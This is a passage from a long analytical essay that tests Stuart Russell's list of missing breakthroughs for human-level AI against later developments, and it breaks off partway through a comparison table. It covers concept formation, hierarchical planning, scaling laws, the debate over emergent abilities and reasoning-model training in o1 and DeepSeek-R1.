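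This is a strong argument against a machine that has to get from raw measurements to modern physics in one step, but a much weaker one against a machine that learns from physics books, which already contain the concepts. Russell points out that scientists had only the written theories of earlier generations, not their original experiences. A network trained on those writings would start roughly where a scientist starts. It would still have to add new concepts, and Russell thought researchers were "a very long way" from machines that could do this as well as people.

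One difficulty is knowing what to pay attention to. A model of gravitational waves needs the masses of the black holes, and a model of traffic on the San Francisco Bay Bridge needs the baseball schedule, but neither needs the other's input. People choose the right inputs because they already know something about both subjects. Russell thought researchers had only rudimentary ideas about how a machine could choose them for itself.

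Inventing concepts is also difficult. Russell imagines a robot that watches people play backgammon and notices that they sometimes move three or four pieces instead of one or two, after rolls of 1-1, 2-2 and so on up to 6-6. The robot could remember six separate rules, or invent the concept of a double and remember one. Programs could already do this in simple cases, but the number of possible concepts grows very fast. A system with 100 concepts can combine three of them in 161,700 ways. If it adds one of these combinations to its concepts and then combines three again, it can make the two choices in about 27 billion ways. Russell was intrigued that deep networks nevertheless found useful features in pictures, such as eyes and stripes, with very simple learning methods. He thought understanding how they did this could be a significant step towards general AI.

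Russell gave a more everyday example in an interview for the Carnegie Council, an ethics organisation in New York (Woodson 2020). He said that a child can learn what a giraffe is from one picture, while machines needed thousands or millions of examples. In his interview with getAbstract, he described the missing ability as using what one already knows to learn from new information, instead of starting from scratch each time.

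One could test for cumulative learning by having a system work in an unfamiliar field for a few months, then giving it and a fresh copy the same new problems from that field. A system that learns cumulatively should need fewer examples than the copy. Russell's full standard also requires that some of the system's advantage come from concepts it formed itself.

### Discovering actions

Russell calls this the most important step towards human-level AI. He estimates that doing a PhD takes a trillion actions, counting every command from the brain to a muscle. Instead of planning each action in advance, people plan to write a thesis, then a chapter, then a paragraph, and leave the finger movements until they are at the keyboard. While writing this part of the book, Russell knew exactly how he would type the next few words. He also planned to have lunch and watch the World Cup final, and had a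 vaguer plan to move back to Berkeley in August.

Planning at several levels saves an enormous amount of work. Suppose a job takes 1,000 small steps and there are ten options at each step. A planner who compares every possible sequence has $10^{1000}$ of them to consider. Now suppose the job breaks down into ten large steps, each large step into ten medium ones, and each medium step into ten small ones, again with ten options each time. The planner has to make one plan at the top level, ten at the next and a hundred at the lowest. Each has ten steps, and therefore $10^{10}$ possible sequences, so the total is

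$$(1 + 10 + 100) \times 10^{10} \approx 10^{12}$$

This works only if each short plan can be made without spoiling the others, but even a rough breakdown helps a lot.

People get most of the large steps in their plans from language and culture. Buying a plane ticket is a single step today, but in 1910 anyone who wanted to fly somewhere had to do research, write letters and negotiate with aviation pioneers. Russell thought existing algorithms could plan at many levels if somebody gave them the levels, but couldn't work out useful large steps for themselves.

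His example is a robot that knows only that it can send electric currents to its motors. Engineers can train it to stand up by rewarding it when its head gets further from the ground. But then only the engineers know that standing up is worth doing. Russell wants the robot to find out for itself that standing is useful, because it makes walking, shaking hands and seeing over walls possible. He also hopes robots will discover useful actions that have no names in any language because no person has thought of them.

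This item needs two tests, because a system that has learned from a lot of text already has most of the actions that people have names for, and so might plan well without discovering any itself. The first test is whether the system can carry out a project lasting weeks, break it into sensible parts and change the plan when something goes wrong. Russell's own test is harder. It is whether a system placed somewhere unfamiliar, without being told which actions are useful, finds some, remembers them and uses them for goals it was never trained on.

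### Managing mental activity

People can choose to some extent what to think about, and they have to learn to do it well. DeepMind's AlphaGo also selects what to compute. Before each move it does millions or billions of small computations, each of which adds a branch to a tree of possible future moves and evaluates the position at the end of that branch. The program picks the next branch using a rough estimate of how much the result will improve its choice of move.

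AlphaGo's computations are fairly easy to organise because they are all of the same kind. Russell guessed that Lee Sedol, the champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, did no more than a few thousand computations per move, but he had many kinds to choose from. He could divide the board into separate fights, set himself a goal such as keeping a group of stones alive, or rule out a whole class of moves because they ignored a threat. Researchers didn't know how to get a machine to manage such a mixture. Russell was sure that AlphaGo's method couldn't work in the real world, where a plan can involve billions of small steps and the choices for the next step are almost unlimited.

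Thinking about a decision is worthwhile if the likely improvement outweighs the time spent. Suppose a driver can take a road that always takes 40 minutes, or one that takes either 30 or 60 with equal probability. Without more information, she should take the first road. If she checks the traffic, she can take the second road whenever it is faster, which is half the time, and her average journey will fall to 35 minutes. So checking is worthwhile if it takes less than five minutes. A generally intelligent system has to make decisions like this constantly, usually without knowing the odds, and it mustn't spend too long making them.

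A test could give a system a mix of easy and hard problems and a fixed amount of computing power to divide among them. If the system manages its thinking well, it should get more right than it would by dividing the computing power equally. It should also try another approach when the first one isn't working, and stop when more thinking is unlikely to change its answer.

### Was anything else missing?

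On page 92 Russell imagines a system with all these abilities and concludes that "it's not obvious that anything else of great significance is missing" from what it would need to be good at achieving its objectives. He adds that the only way to be sure is to build it and see. On page 78 he allows that there may be more problems after these, "but not very many more".

Russell wasn't always so definite about the number. He gave getAbstract the same four items as in the book, but in *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, a June 2020 podcast from 80,000 Hours, he spoke of "another half dozen" problems and said it was quite possible that a new one would appear after those. He thought the system would already be impressive by then, capable of planning and running a big military campaign, for example. The difference between four and six doesn't matter much, since the problems can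 be divided up in different ways. More importantly, he expected a very powerful system even if the list turned out to be incomplete.

Russell's method of finding missing pieces can't reveal problems that show up only after researchers have solved earlier ones. Nobody can see how a machine will go wrong in the tenth month of a project if it can't get through the first day. So his list is more convincing as a set of things AI needed than as a complete set.

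He also left out some hard problems because he didn't think they needed a conceptual breakthrough. The roboticist Stefanie Tellex told him that most robots can't pick up most objects most of the time. Russell expected 3D printing to provide better hands and sensors, and he thought existing learning methods were quickly improving robots' skills. He guessed that researchers would probably solve the core problems within a decade.

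### Szilard's walk

Russell's main evidence that nobody can predict breakthroughs is the story of Rutherford and Szilard. He had used it before the book, in *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014), an essay for Edge.org. The essay opens with Szilard's memory of the night in March 1939 when he saw experimental evidence that a chain reaction was possible.

Rutherford, who had discovered the proton and was perhaps the most distinguished nuclear physicist of his time, dismissed atomic power. The next morning, the Hungarian physicist Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Russell writes that the problem went from impossible to "essentially solved" in less than 24 hours (p. 8).

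The story shows that a leading expert can be completely wrong about what is possible, even a day before somebody works out how to do it. We can't judge from it how often this happens, because people remember Rutherford's remark for its bad timing and forget the many dismissals that turned out to be right.

"Essentially solved" also goes too far. In 1933 Szilard didn't know of any element that could sustain a chain reaction. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence that uranium atoms split in late 1938, and Szilard's experiment in March 1939 showed that splitting uranium atoms release extra neutrons. The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, more than nine years after the walk, and produced about half a watt.

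Szilard's idea came suddenly, but it took years to turn it into a usable capability. The chain reaction also needed a later breakthrough, the discovery that uranium splits. After 1939 many physicists could see that a bomb might be coming, but governments had to spend huge sums before anyone had one. By 1941, someone who followed the work could have reasonably guessed the date of the first reactor, which nobody could have predicted in 1933.

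The delay might be shorter for AI because researchers can test a new training method on computers they already own, whereas nuclear physicists first needed uranium to be mined and purified. But researchers will probably test the method on small systems, and it may need many changes before it works on large ones. We can't tell from the nuclear case how long that will take.

### How sudden Russell expected progress to be

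On pages 77 and 78, Russell writes that if AI needed just one breakthrough like Szilard's, some form of superintelligence "could arrive quite suddenly", and people would probably be unprepared. But he is fairly confident that there is still some time to prepare, because several major breakthroughs are missing.

Some made-up numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose that a missing breakthrough takes ten years on average and is equally likely to come in any month until somebody finds it, and that researchers work on all the missing ones at the same time. If one is missing, the chance of finding it within two years is about 18%. If four are missing, the chance of finding all of them within two years is about one in a thousand:

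$$1 - e^{-2/10} \approx 0.18 \qquad\qquad 0.18^4 \approx 0.001$$

Once researchers find three of the four, though, the chance of finishing within two years is back to 18%. The calculation assumes that the discoveries are independent. If one method provided several of the abilities, progress could be much faster than a list of separate problems suggests.

Russell expected the abilities to arrive at different times. He thought cumulative learning was very far away. He told Woodson that the 2010s had been the decade when researchers figured out vision and that the 2020s would be the decade for language, though the results wouldn't be perfect. This suggests years of improvement rather than a single leap. On page 90, however, he says the advance in discovering actions "could occur any moment" if someone put existing ideas together in the right way. He mentions a 2018 DeepMind paper about a system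 that played a capture-the-flag video game. The paper claimed a new way to represent events at more than one timescale. Russell says he isn't completely sure what this means, but he thinks it sounds like progress.

Russell also thought success in AI was "quite unlikely" within the next few years, since one breakthrough could come tomorrow and still leave the others missing. He usually refuses to give a date for superintelligent AI, but when he does, he says around eighty years, which is later than most AI researchers expected at the time. He tells the nuclear story to argue that people should prepare early in case it comes much sooner. He also quotes an even vaguer forecast from a 1977 interview with John McCarthy, who thought AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and would take between five and 500 years.

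Russell also avoided giving dates because he didn't think there was a clear threshold to cross and expected superhuman systems for biomedical research, corporate planning and other areas "well before" a completely general one. This is evidence against a sudden jump. If he is right, AI should have large effects before it reaches human level at everything.

Russell does expect a leap in how much a machine could read. In an endnote on page 306, he assumes that understanding a page takes about $10^{11}$ operations, or as much computation as a laptop does in a minute. By his figures, one of Google's specialised AI processors does about $10^{17}$ operations a second, so it could read a million pages a second. Eighty million books of 200 pages each would take about four and a half hours. This quantifies Bostrom's text overhang, though such a machine would probably have read much of the text earlier,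 when it was still bad at reading.

Russell makes a similar claim about planning. A machine that could discover its own actions would look further ahead than people and take far more information into account, so in a conflict people would lose "before it even started". That may be true of a machine that discovers actions as well as people do, but an early version that finds mostly useless actions wouldn't benefit as much from its speed and memory.

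### What reviewers made of it

Scott Alexander reviewed the book in January 2020 in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*. He says Russell argues for "a much weaker proposition" than Bostrom and doesn't assume an extremely fast takeoff. He fairly reads Russell's case for worrying as needing only that AI will become smarter than people at some point if technology keeps advancing. Alexander hardly touches the list of breakthroughs because he chose to discuss the chapters on the debate about AI risk, Russell's proposals for control and the misuse of AI.

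A less friendly review on the forum LessWrong, also called *Book review*, says that Russell "dismisses recursive self-improvement and fast takeoff" for reasons that "sound suspicious". The reviewer can't tell whether Russell has good intuitions that he hasn't explained or ignores these scenarios because they aren't mainstream enough. "Dismisses" seems too strong. On pages 142 to 144, Russell discusses recursive self-improvement as the mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965. He finds it plausible but allows that it might stall. He also warns that a real intelligence explosion would leave no time to solve the problem of control.

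The same reviewer calls the first half of the book, which includes the list, a somewhat historical view of AI for readers who know little about it, and says "It's ok." The podcast host Robert Wiblin did explain the list to his listeners, in a summary adapted from one by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. According to the summary, Russell thought better algorithms mattered more than better hardware. But Wiblin spent most of the interview on how to control advanced AI and didn't ask whether more computing power might supply some of the missing abilities.

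The 80,000 Hours interviewer asked Russell about Shah's view that AI would probably develop gradually, which would give researchers time to find safety problems and fix them. Russell replied that people often fail to fix problems even after they have noticed them, and he gave the harmful effects of social media as an example. He didn't argue in his reply that development would be sudden.

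## 2018 to 2023: language ability grows with scale

Language was the first item on Russell's list, and machines acquired most of it within about four years of his book. The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis also thought it was missing. In *Rebooting AI*, a sceptical book published the same year as Russell's, they wrote that if they could give computers one new gift, it would be the understanding of language.

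Most of the progress came from training larger versions of one kind of model on more text. Russell had described something similar in chess, where the ratings of the best programs rose in an almost straight line for thirty years from 1965, mainly because faster computers could look further ahead (pages 62 and 63). The programs' basic design dated from 1950. Extending the line correctly predicted that a computer would beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Faster machines can therefore give better answers, rather than just wrong answers sooner, if their design improves with speed. Next-token prediction turned out to be such a design for language.

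### What a model learns by predicting the next token

Pretraining contains no grammar rules and no facts, but a model that picks some up will predict the next token better.

If a text begins "The keys to the cabinet", a program that only tracked which words often appear side by side might predict "is" next, because "cabinet is" is more common than "cabinet are". A model that connects the verb with "keys" will predict "are". If it raises the probability of "are" from 0.50 to 0.98, its loss at that token falls by about 0.67. The same connection helps with millions of other sentences, so training keeps strengthening it. Models learn facts in a similar way, because a model can't reliably continue "The capital of Mongolia is" unless its parameters somehow store the answer.

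Predicting some tokens also requires inference. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four researchers behind the first GPT model, gives the example of a detective novel that reveals the murderer's name on the last page. To predict the name, a reader has to follow the plot and weigh the clues. A model could also get it right by a simpler rule, such as that the least suspicious character is often guilty, so a correct guess doesn't prove that it followed the plot.

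Tokens like this are rare, so learning to predict them barely lowers a model's average loss. If one token in a thousand depends on a certain kind of inference, and a model raises its probability for those tokens from 0.1 to 0.9, its loss on each of them falls by 2.2, but its average loss falls by only 0.002. A large change in what a model can do may therefore hardly show in its average loss. Learning spelling, grammar and common facts lowers the average much more, so a model tends to learn them first, and a small one may have no capacity left for anything else.

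Pretraining compares each of a model's guesses with what a person actually wrote, so errors don't compound as they did in NELL, which treated its own mistakes as facts to learn from. If a model has learned that Nepal is another name for the United States, it will predict most sentences about Nepal badly, and training will push it away from the mistake. The correction depends on the text, though, so a model can still learn errors that are common there.

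### From GPT-1 to GPT-4

OpenAI published the first GPT model in June 2018, and Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues described it in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. Unlabelled text was abundant, but examples that people had labelled for a particular task, such as answering questions, were scarce. So the researchers pretrained the model on unlabelled text and then fine-tuned it, training it a little more on the labelled examples for each task. GPT-2 and GPT-3 kept nearly the same design but were much larger. GPT-3 could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no further training.

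Several tests from those years measured language and common sense. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that is ambiguous unless the reader knows something about the world. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. Random guessing scores about 50%. WinoGrande is a larger, harder set of such sentences. GLUE and its harder successor, SuperGLUE, each average the scores from several tests of reading and inference. People score about 90 on SuperGLUE. MMLU has four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, so random guessing scores about 25%.

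| Model | Date | Parameters | Training text | Some scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million | about 7,000 unpublished books | GLUE 72.8 (earlier record 68.9) |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 8 million web documents | Winograd schemas 70.7% |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens | Winograd schemas 88.6%, SuperGLUE 71.8, MMLU 43.9% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | not disclosed | not disclosed | WinoGrande 87.5%, MMLU 86.4% |

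The scores don't form one series, because GPT-1 had extra training for each test and GPT-2 had none. MMLU best shows the progress of the later years. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports MMLU scores of 60.0% for Gopher (December 2021) and 67.6% for Chinchilla (March 2022), two DeepMind models that came between GPT-3 and GPT-4. It also gives the average prediction of 73 competitive forecasters, who expected the best score to be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023, a level Chinchilla passed fifteen months early.

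Progress that surprises forecasters can still be steady. From GPT-3 to Chinchilla, MMLU scores rose by 23.7 points in 22 months, or a little over one point a month. GPT-4 came a year after Chinchilla and scored 18.8 points higher, a gain that would have taken about seventeen and a half months at the earlier rate. GPT-4 was therefore a jump of between five and six months by AI Impacts' formula, which is noticeable but far less than the ten years AI Impacts requires for a substantial jump.

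When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many more people could suddenly try a large language model, and it was easier to talk to. But OpenAI put GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT, at 70.0% on MMLU, only slightly above what Chinchilla had scored eight months before the release. ChatGPT still seemed a much more sudden advance than earlier models. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across several sciences, says that language models suddenly seemed to have abilities that some people had thought were a decade away or impossible.

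Larger models did not improve on every test. Hoffmann and colleagues report that Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, scored 70.1% on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, without examples in the prompt. The smaller GPT-3 scored 70.2%, although Gopher had beaten it by 16 points on exam questions. Chinchilla scored 74.9% on WinoGrande.

All these scores are now out of date. Other models passed the human average on SuperGLUE in early 2021, and the leading models have scored around 90% on MMLU since 2024, close to its creators' estimate for human experts. As of 2026, none of these tests can distinguish the best models from good ones. The questions have also been on the internet for years, so they may be in a model's training data. Hoffmann and colleagues raised this concern in 2022, because Chinchilla was trained on four times as much text as Gopher, and that text was more likely to include passages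 from some of the tests.

### A formula for the loss

Test scores jump around, but the loss of these models follows a fairly regular curve. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted a formula for their loss at the end of training:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor. It is above zero because even someone who knew everything about English couldn't be sure of the next word. The term with $N$ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the term with $D$ is the extra loss from training it for a limited time on a limited amount of text. $A$ and $B$ set the size of these terms, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

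The 2022 fit has $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and read 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 for each parameter. At the same ratio, a model with one billion parameters would read 20 billion tokens, and its loss would be

$$1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(10^{9})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(2 \times 10^{10})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58$$

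For the model with 70 billion parameters it would be

$$1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7 \times 10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4 \times 10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.94$$

A loss of 2.58 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8% for the actual next token, and a loss of 1.94 to about 14%. Training the larger model takes about 4,900 times as much computing power, because it has 70 times as many parameters and uses 70 times as much text. The gain looks modest for so much extra computing power, but it separates a model that writes clumsy paragraphs from one that passes many university exams.

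The formula also changed how laboratories used their computing power. A 2020 rule from Jared Kaplan and colleagues was to use a tenfold increase in computing power to make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and text should grow at equal rates. They tested this with Chinchilla, which was a quarter of Gopher's size and was trained on more than four times as much text, using about the same computing power. It beat Gopher on almost every test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the earlier rule to the use of results from models that had not finished training. Correcting that measurement raised the MMLU score by 7.6 points, with hardly any change to the model's design.

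The formula itself needed correcting too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results from a published chart, using the colour of each dot to work out the loss. The 2022 formula did not fit them well. The program that fitted it had stopped too early, and the published value of $\beta$ was rounded enough to cause noticeable errors. The original error margins were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The new fit is

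$$L(N,D) = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

The corrected fit gives losses of 2.53 and 1.97 for the same two models, so the correction hardly changes the predicted losses. It matters more for deciding how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training text. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the 2022 fit implies that a developer with the computing power used to train Chinchilla should use about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the 20 that DeepMind used. The corrected fit gives about 20.

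Later work supports the main recommendation but not every number. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) finds that the recommendation holds up well, and explains that the best ratio stays nearly constant because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are almost equal. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that small fitting choices can change the conclusions and that many papers leave out details needed to check them. A formula in *Skaling* (2026) often predicts better than the one from 2022. On one set of results, its error for untested model sizes was about a third as large. Developers also have a good reason to ignore the ratio of 20, since a smaller model trained on far more text is cheaper to run.

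In all these versions, the loss falls smoothly as models grow. With the corrected fit, a developer who wants to halve both shrinking terms needs about seven times as many parameters and seven times as much text, and so about 50 times as much computing power. Someone who knows the budget can forecast the loss quite well. But the loss is an average over all tokens, and it doesn't show what a model will be able to do.

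### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) describes dozens of abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. It calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a test of simple arithmetic, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models with around ten billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

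The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given a single example, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers thought the design might be at fault and suggested training a model that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored above chance while still reading only left to right, so the problem had been GPT-3's size rather than its design. That PaLM had 540 billion parameters and the next smaller version had 62 billion, so nobody can tell from these results whether the ability appeared suddenly or developed gradually between those sizes.

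In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the scoring creates the effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, summarises their argument: the share of exactly correct answers can change abruptly while the probability of the right answer improves smoothly. Suppose that an answer is ten tokens long, that a test gives no credit unless all ten are right, and that mistakes are independent. As accuracy on a single token goes from 0.80 to 0.90 to 0.99, the chance of a correct answer is

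$$0.80^{10} \approx 0.11 \qquad 0.90^{10} \approx 0.35 \qquad 0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$$

The average number of correct tokens only rises from 8 to 9 to 9.9 out of ten. The same arithmetic applies to a task that needs several abilities at once. It may also explain why GPT-3 needed 13 billion parameters for three-digit sums and 175 billion for sums with four or five digits.

A pass mark can have the same effect on a test that doesn't need long answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a model's hidden score improves gradually but the test only records whether that score exceeds a threshold. If the hidden scores follow a bell curve, and each larger model moves the whole curve up by one standard deviation, the pass rate might go from 0.1% to 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%. Most of the rise happens over three or four models, even though each model improves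 on the last by the same amount.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They checked six of their tasks and found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving at model sizes where the scores were still flat. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because abilities also seemed to appear abruptly on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer. This is only a partial defence, because multiple choice has a threshold too. A model scores nothing on a question until it gives the right option a higher probability than every wrong one.

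All-or-nothing scoring can still be appropriate. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, and so is a program that doesn't run. If people benefit only from complete answers, the jump in usefulness is real. But Schaeffer and colleagues' argument undermines the claim that nobody could have seen the jump coming, because a researcher who tracks accuracy on single tokens can extend that trend and estimate when whole answers will become reliable.

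Research from 2025 and 2026 finds that better scoring removes some sudden changes but not all of them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers have seen sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples, and in a model's internal workings during a single training run. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses a finding by Du and colleagues that performance on some tasks stays at chance until a model's pretraining loss falls below a certain value, and that this threshold remains under continuous scoring. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) uses changes in the vocabulary of small models to detect a reorganisation that isn't visible in the ordinary loss curve.

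Luck can also make an ability look sudden. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, notes that models of the same size can fall into two groups depending on the random numbers used at the start of training. Suppose every model scores either 25% or 75% on some test, and the share scoring 75% grows from one in ten to nine in ten as models get larger. The average score then rises gradually from 30% to 70%, but a laboratory that can afford only one large training run will see either no change or a leap.

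Others doubt that the new abilities are separate from one another. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), a complexity science paper, mentions the argument that larger models are simply better at using examples in a prompt and at following instructions. Both skills improve predictably, and together they could make many tasks possible at about the same time.

Even if all these transitions are genuine, they don't add up to a leap in general ability, because they happen at very different model sizes. In Wei and colleagues' list, a method for adding eight-digit numbers starts to help at 40 million parameters, while above-chance scores on Word in Context come at 540 billion, over 13,000 times larger. The thresholds also change. Training on written instructions made models with eight billion parameters or fewer worse in one study, but other researchers soon got it to work on smaller models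 with a different design. Many sudden gains spread across different sizes look like gradual improvement overall. They would look like a single leap only for a job that needs all the abilities at once, and only if the last few arrived close together.

### Russell's tests for language

The school science question about the roller-skate race was the first to be solved. Russell had taken it from work around Project Aristo, at the Allen Institute for AI. In September 2019, a month before his book came out, the institute announced that Aristo had scored over 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in a New York science exam for thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds. Three years earlier, the best entry in a public competition on similar questions had scored about 60%. Much of the improvement came from adding pretrained language models.

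Russell's Watergate task is much harder to judge. GPT-4 could write a sensible account of the impeachment process and explain the evidence against Nixon, which the systems of 2019 could not have done. But its training data included Nixon's resignation, and at its release it could process at most about fifty pages at a time. One case would not be enough to judge even a model trained without the outcome, because a forecast of a 40% chance of resignation isn't clearly right or wrong when Nixon resigns. Researchers would need to test the model on dozens of political crises and have historians mark its explanations.

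By 2023 machines had most of the abilities Russell listed under language. They could read ordinary text, draw on facts from many sources and answer questions that need common sense. They were weaker at long chains of reasoning, though this improved once developers trained models specifically to reason. Nobody had shown that they could read a whole archive and reach a sound judgement about what would happen next.

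Russell was right to suspect that no single breakthrough would stop the spiral that made NELL fail, at least if a breakthrough means an insight into how understanding works. But he expected the solution to involve hand-written knowledge and more elaborate ways of representing facts, and the successful systems used neither. He had also written that human-level AI was not a matter of more data and bigger computers, but for language, given next-token prediction and the transformer, it mostly was. In a later statement to the US Senate, Russell said that AI research had for most of its history divided intelligence into parts and built each one deliberately, but that in vision, speech and now language, the main approach had become training one large network from end to end.

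### Is it understanding?

Russell told getAbstract that AI needed "real, rather than superficial" understanding of language. Test scores can't settle whether a system has real understanding, since it might do well by superficial means.

The best evidence for real understanding comes from looking inside the models. In March 2025 Anthropic published a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers found that the model first activates an internal representation of Texas and then uses it to arrive at Austin. When they replaced the representation of Texas with that of California, the model answered Sacramento. One would expect this from a system that combines two facts, and it would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". People who think models understand language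 can also point out that nobody programmed this step, which developed because it helped to predict text.

However, a model can predict data well without learning the laws that produced it. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict the orbits of simulated planets, which it did well, and then trained it further to predict the forces acting on them. Someone who understood Newton's law of gravitation would find this easy, but the model's predicted forces followed a nonsensical law that differed between sets of planets. The transformer was far smaller than GPT-4 and wasn't trained on physics texts. Still, the result shows that a network can get the right answers from many local rules of thumb instead of one general principle. *Large Language Models and Emergence* similarly holds that intelligence should let a system do more with less by finding simple descriptions that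 cover many cases.

Marcus still thinks that something essential is missing. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he accepts that language models are useful but thinks they probably won't bring the revolution that developers promised. His position has become harder to defend for language than for AI in general, because models now do many of the things people once said a machine without understanding could never do.

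The two experiments don't really contradict each other. A model can combine facts properly in one area and rely on shallow tricks in another, and its answers may look equally good until somebody changes the question. Russell's opinion was less definite than either side's. In an interview with CNN (2023), he compared general-purpose AI to a jigsaw puzzle and language models to one of its pieces. He said researchers had almost no idea what was going on inside language models, so they didn't yet know the shape of that piece and couldn't tell how it fitted with the others.

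## 2024 to 2025: models trained to reason

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Such reasoning models are the best recent test of whether one new idea produces a jump in capability. The method differed from scaling up pretraining, it reached the public on a known date, and another laboratory soon applied it to a model whose earlier scores are on record.

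### Working in steps

A transformer does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes, so writing out intermediate steps before answering a hard problem lets it do more calculation and use its earlier results. In 2022 Jason Wei and others at Google put worked solutions in the prompt, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting, and raised the largest PaLM model's score on primary-school word problems from 18% to 57%. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that just adding "Let's think step by step" to a question also helped.

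A model prompted like this can only imitate how people write solutions, and people usually leave out their failed attempts and their checking. Also in 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a model write its own solutions, kept the ones that reached the right answer, and trained the model on those. So weaker versions of the idea existed two years before o1, as Christiano would have expected.

### How the training works

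OpenAI has said little about how it trained o1. The fullest public account of such training comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a reasoning model called R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only been through pretraining.

At each training step, the model gets 32 questions, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and writes 16 answers to each. A program checks the answers by comparing the final result with the known solution or by running the code on test cases. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. (There is a separate reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places.) The program then scores each answer against the others in its group:

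$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose a group has eight answers and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these scores. To keep the model from changing too much at once, training also limits how much a single update can gain by shifting an answer's probability, and penalises the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself.

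Nobody grades the individual steps, so a bad step in a right answer gets reinforced along with the good ones. But R1-Zero wrote over five million answers during training. Over that many answers, if the model is right more often when it checks a result than when it doesn't, it will gradually check more.

Under this formula, a model can learn to solve a question only if some of its attempts are already right. If one answer in 16 is right, it scores +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing about how to solve the question. In 16 attempts, a model that solves a problem one time in ten has an 81% chance of at least one success, while a model that solves it one time in a thousand has a 1.6% chance. The same training would have done very little for GPT-2. It had a large effect in 2024 because pretraining had already produced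 models that sometimes got hard problems right.

In Bostrom's terms, the pretrained models were an overhang that was cheap to use. Guo and colleagues estimated that training R1 cost $294,000, including R1-Zero but not their earlier experiments on a smaller model. Assuming the same hardware prices, DeepSeek had estimated that training V3 cost about $5.6 million.

### What o1 and R1 gained

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over more than 10,000 training steps. The only sudden increase came at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer. When the trained model answered each question 16 times and went with the most common answer, it scored 86.7%.

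R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek made the final R1 in several more stages, using examples of readable reasoning, ordinary writing, and rewards for helpfulness. The AIME score rose only from 77.9% to 79.8%, but the score on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general requests, rose from 24.7 to 87.6. So reinforcement learning on checkable problems produced nearly all the mathematical ability, and fairly ordinary engineering made the model one that people would want to use.

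Guo and colleagues compare R1 with other models, taking o1's scores from OpenAI's reports:

| Test | GPT-4o (May 2024) | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 (December 2024) | DeepSeek-R1 |
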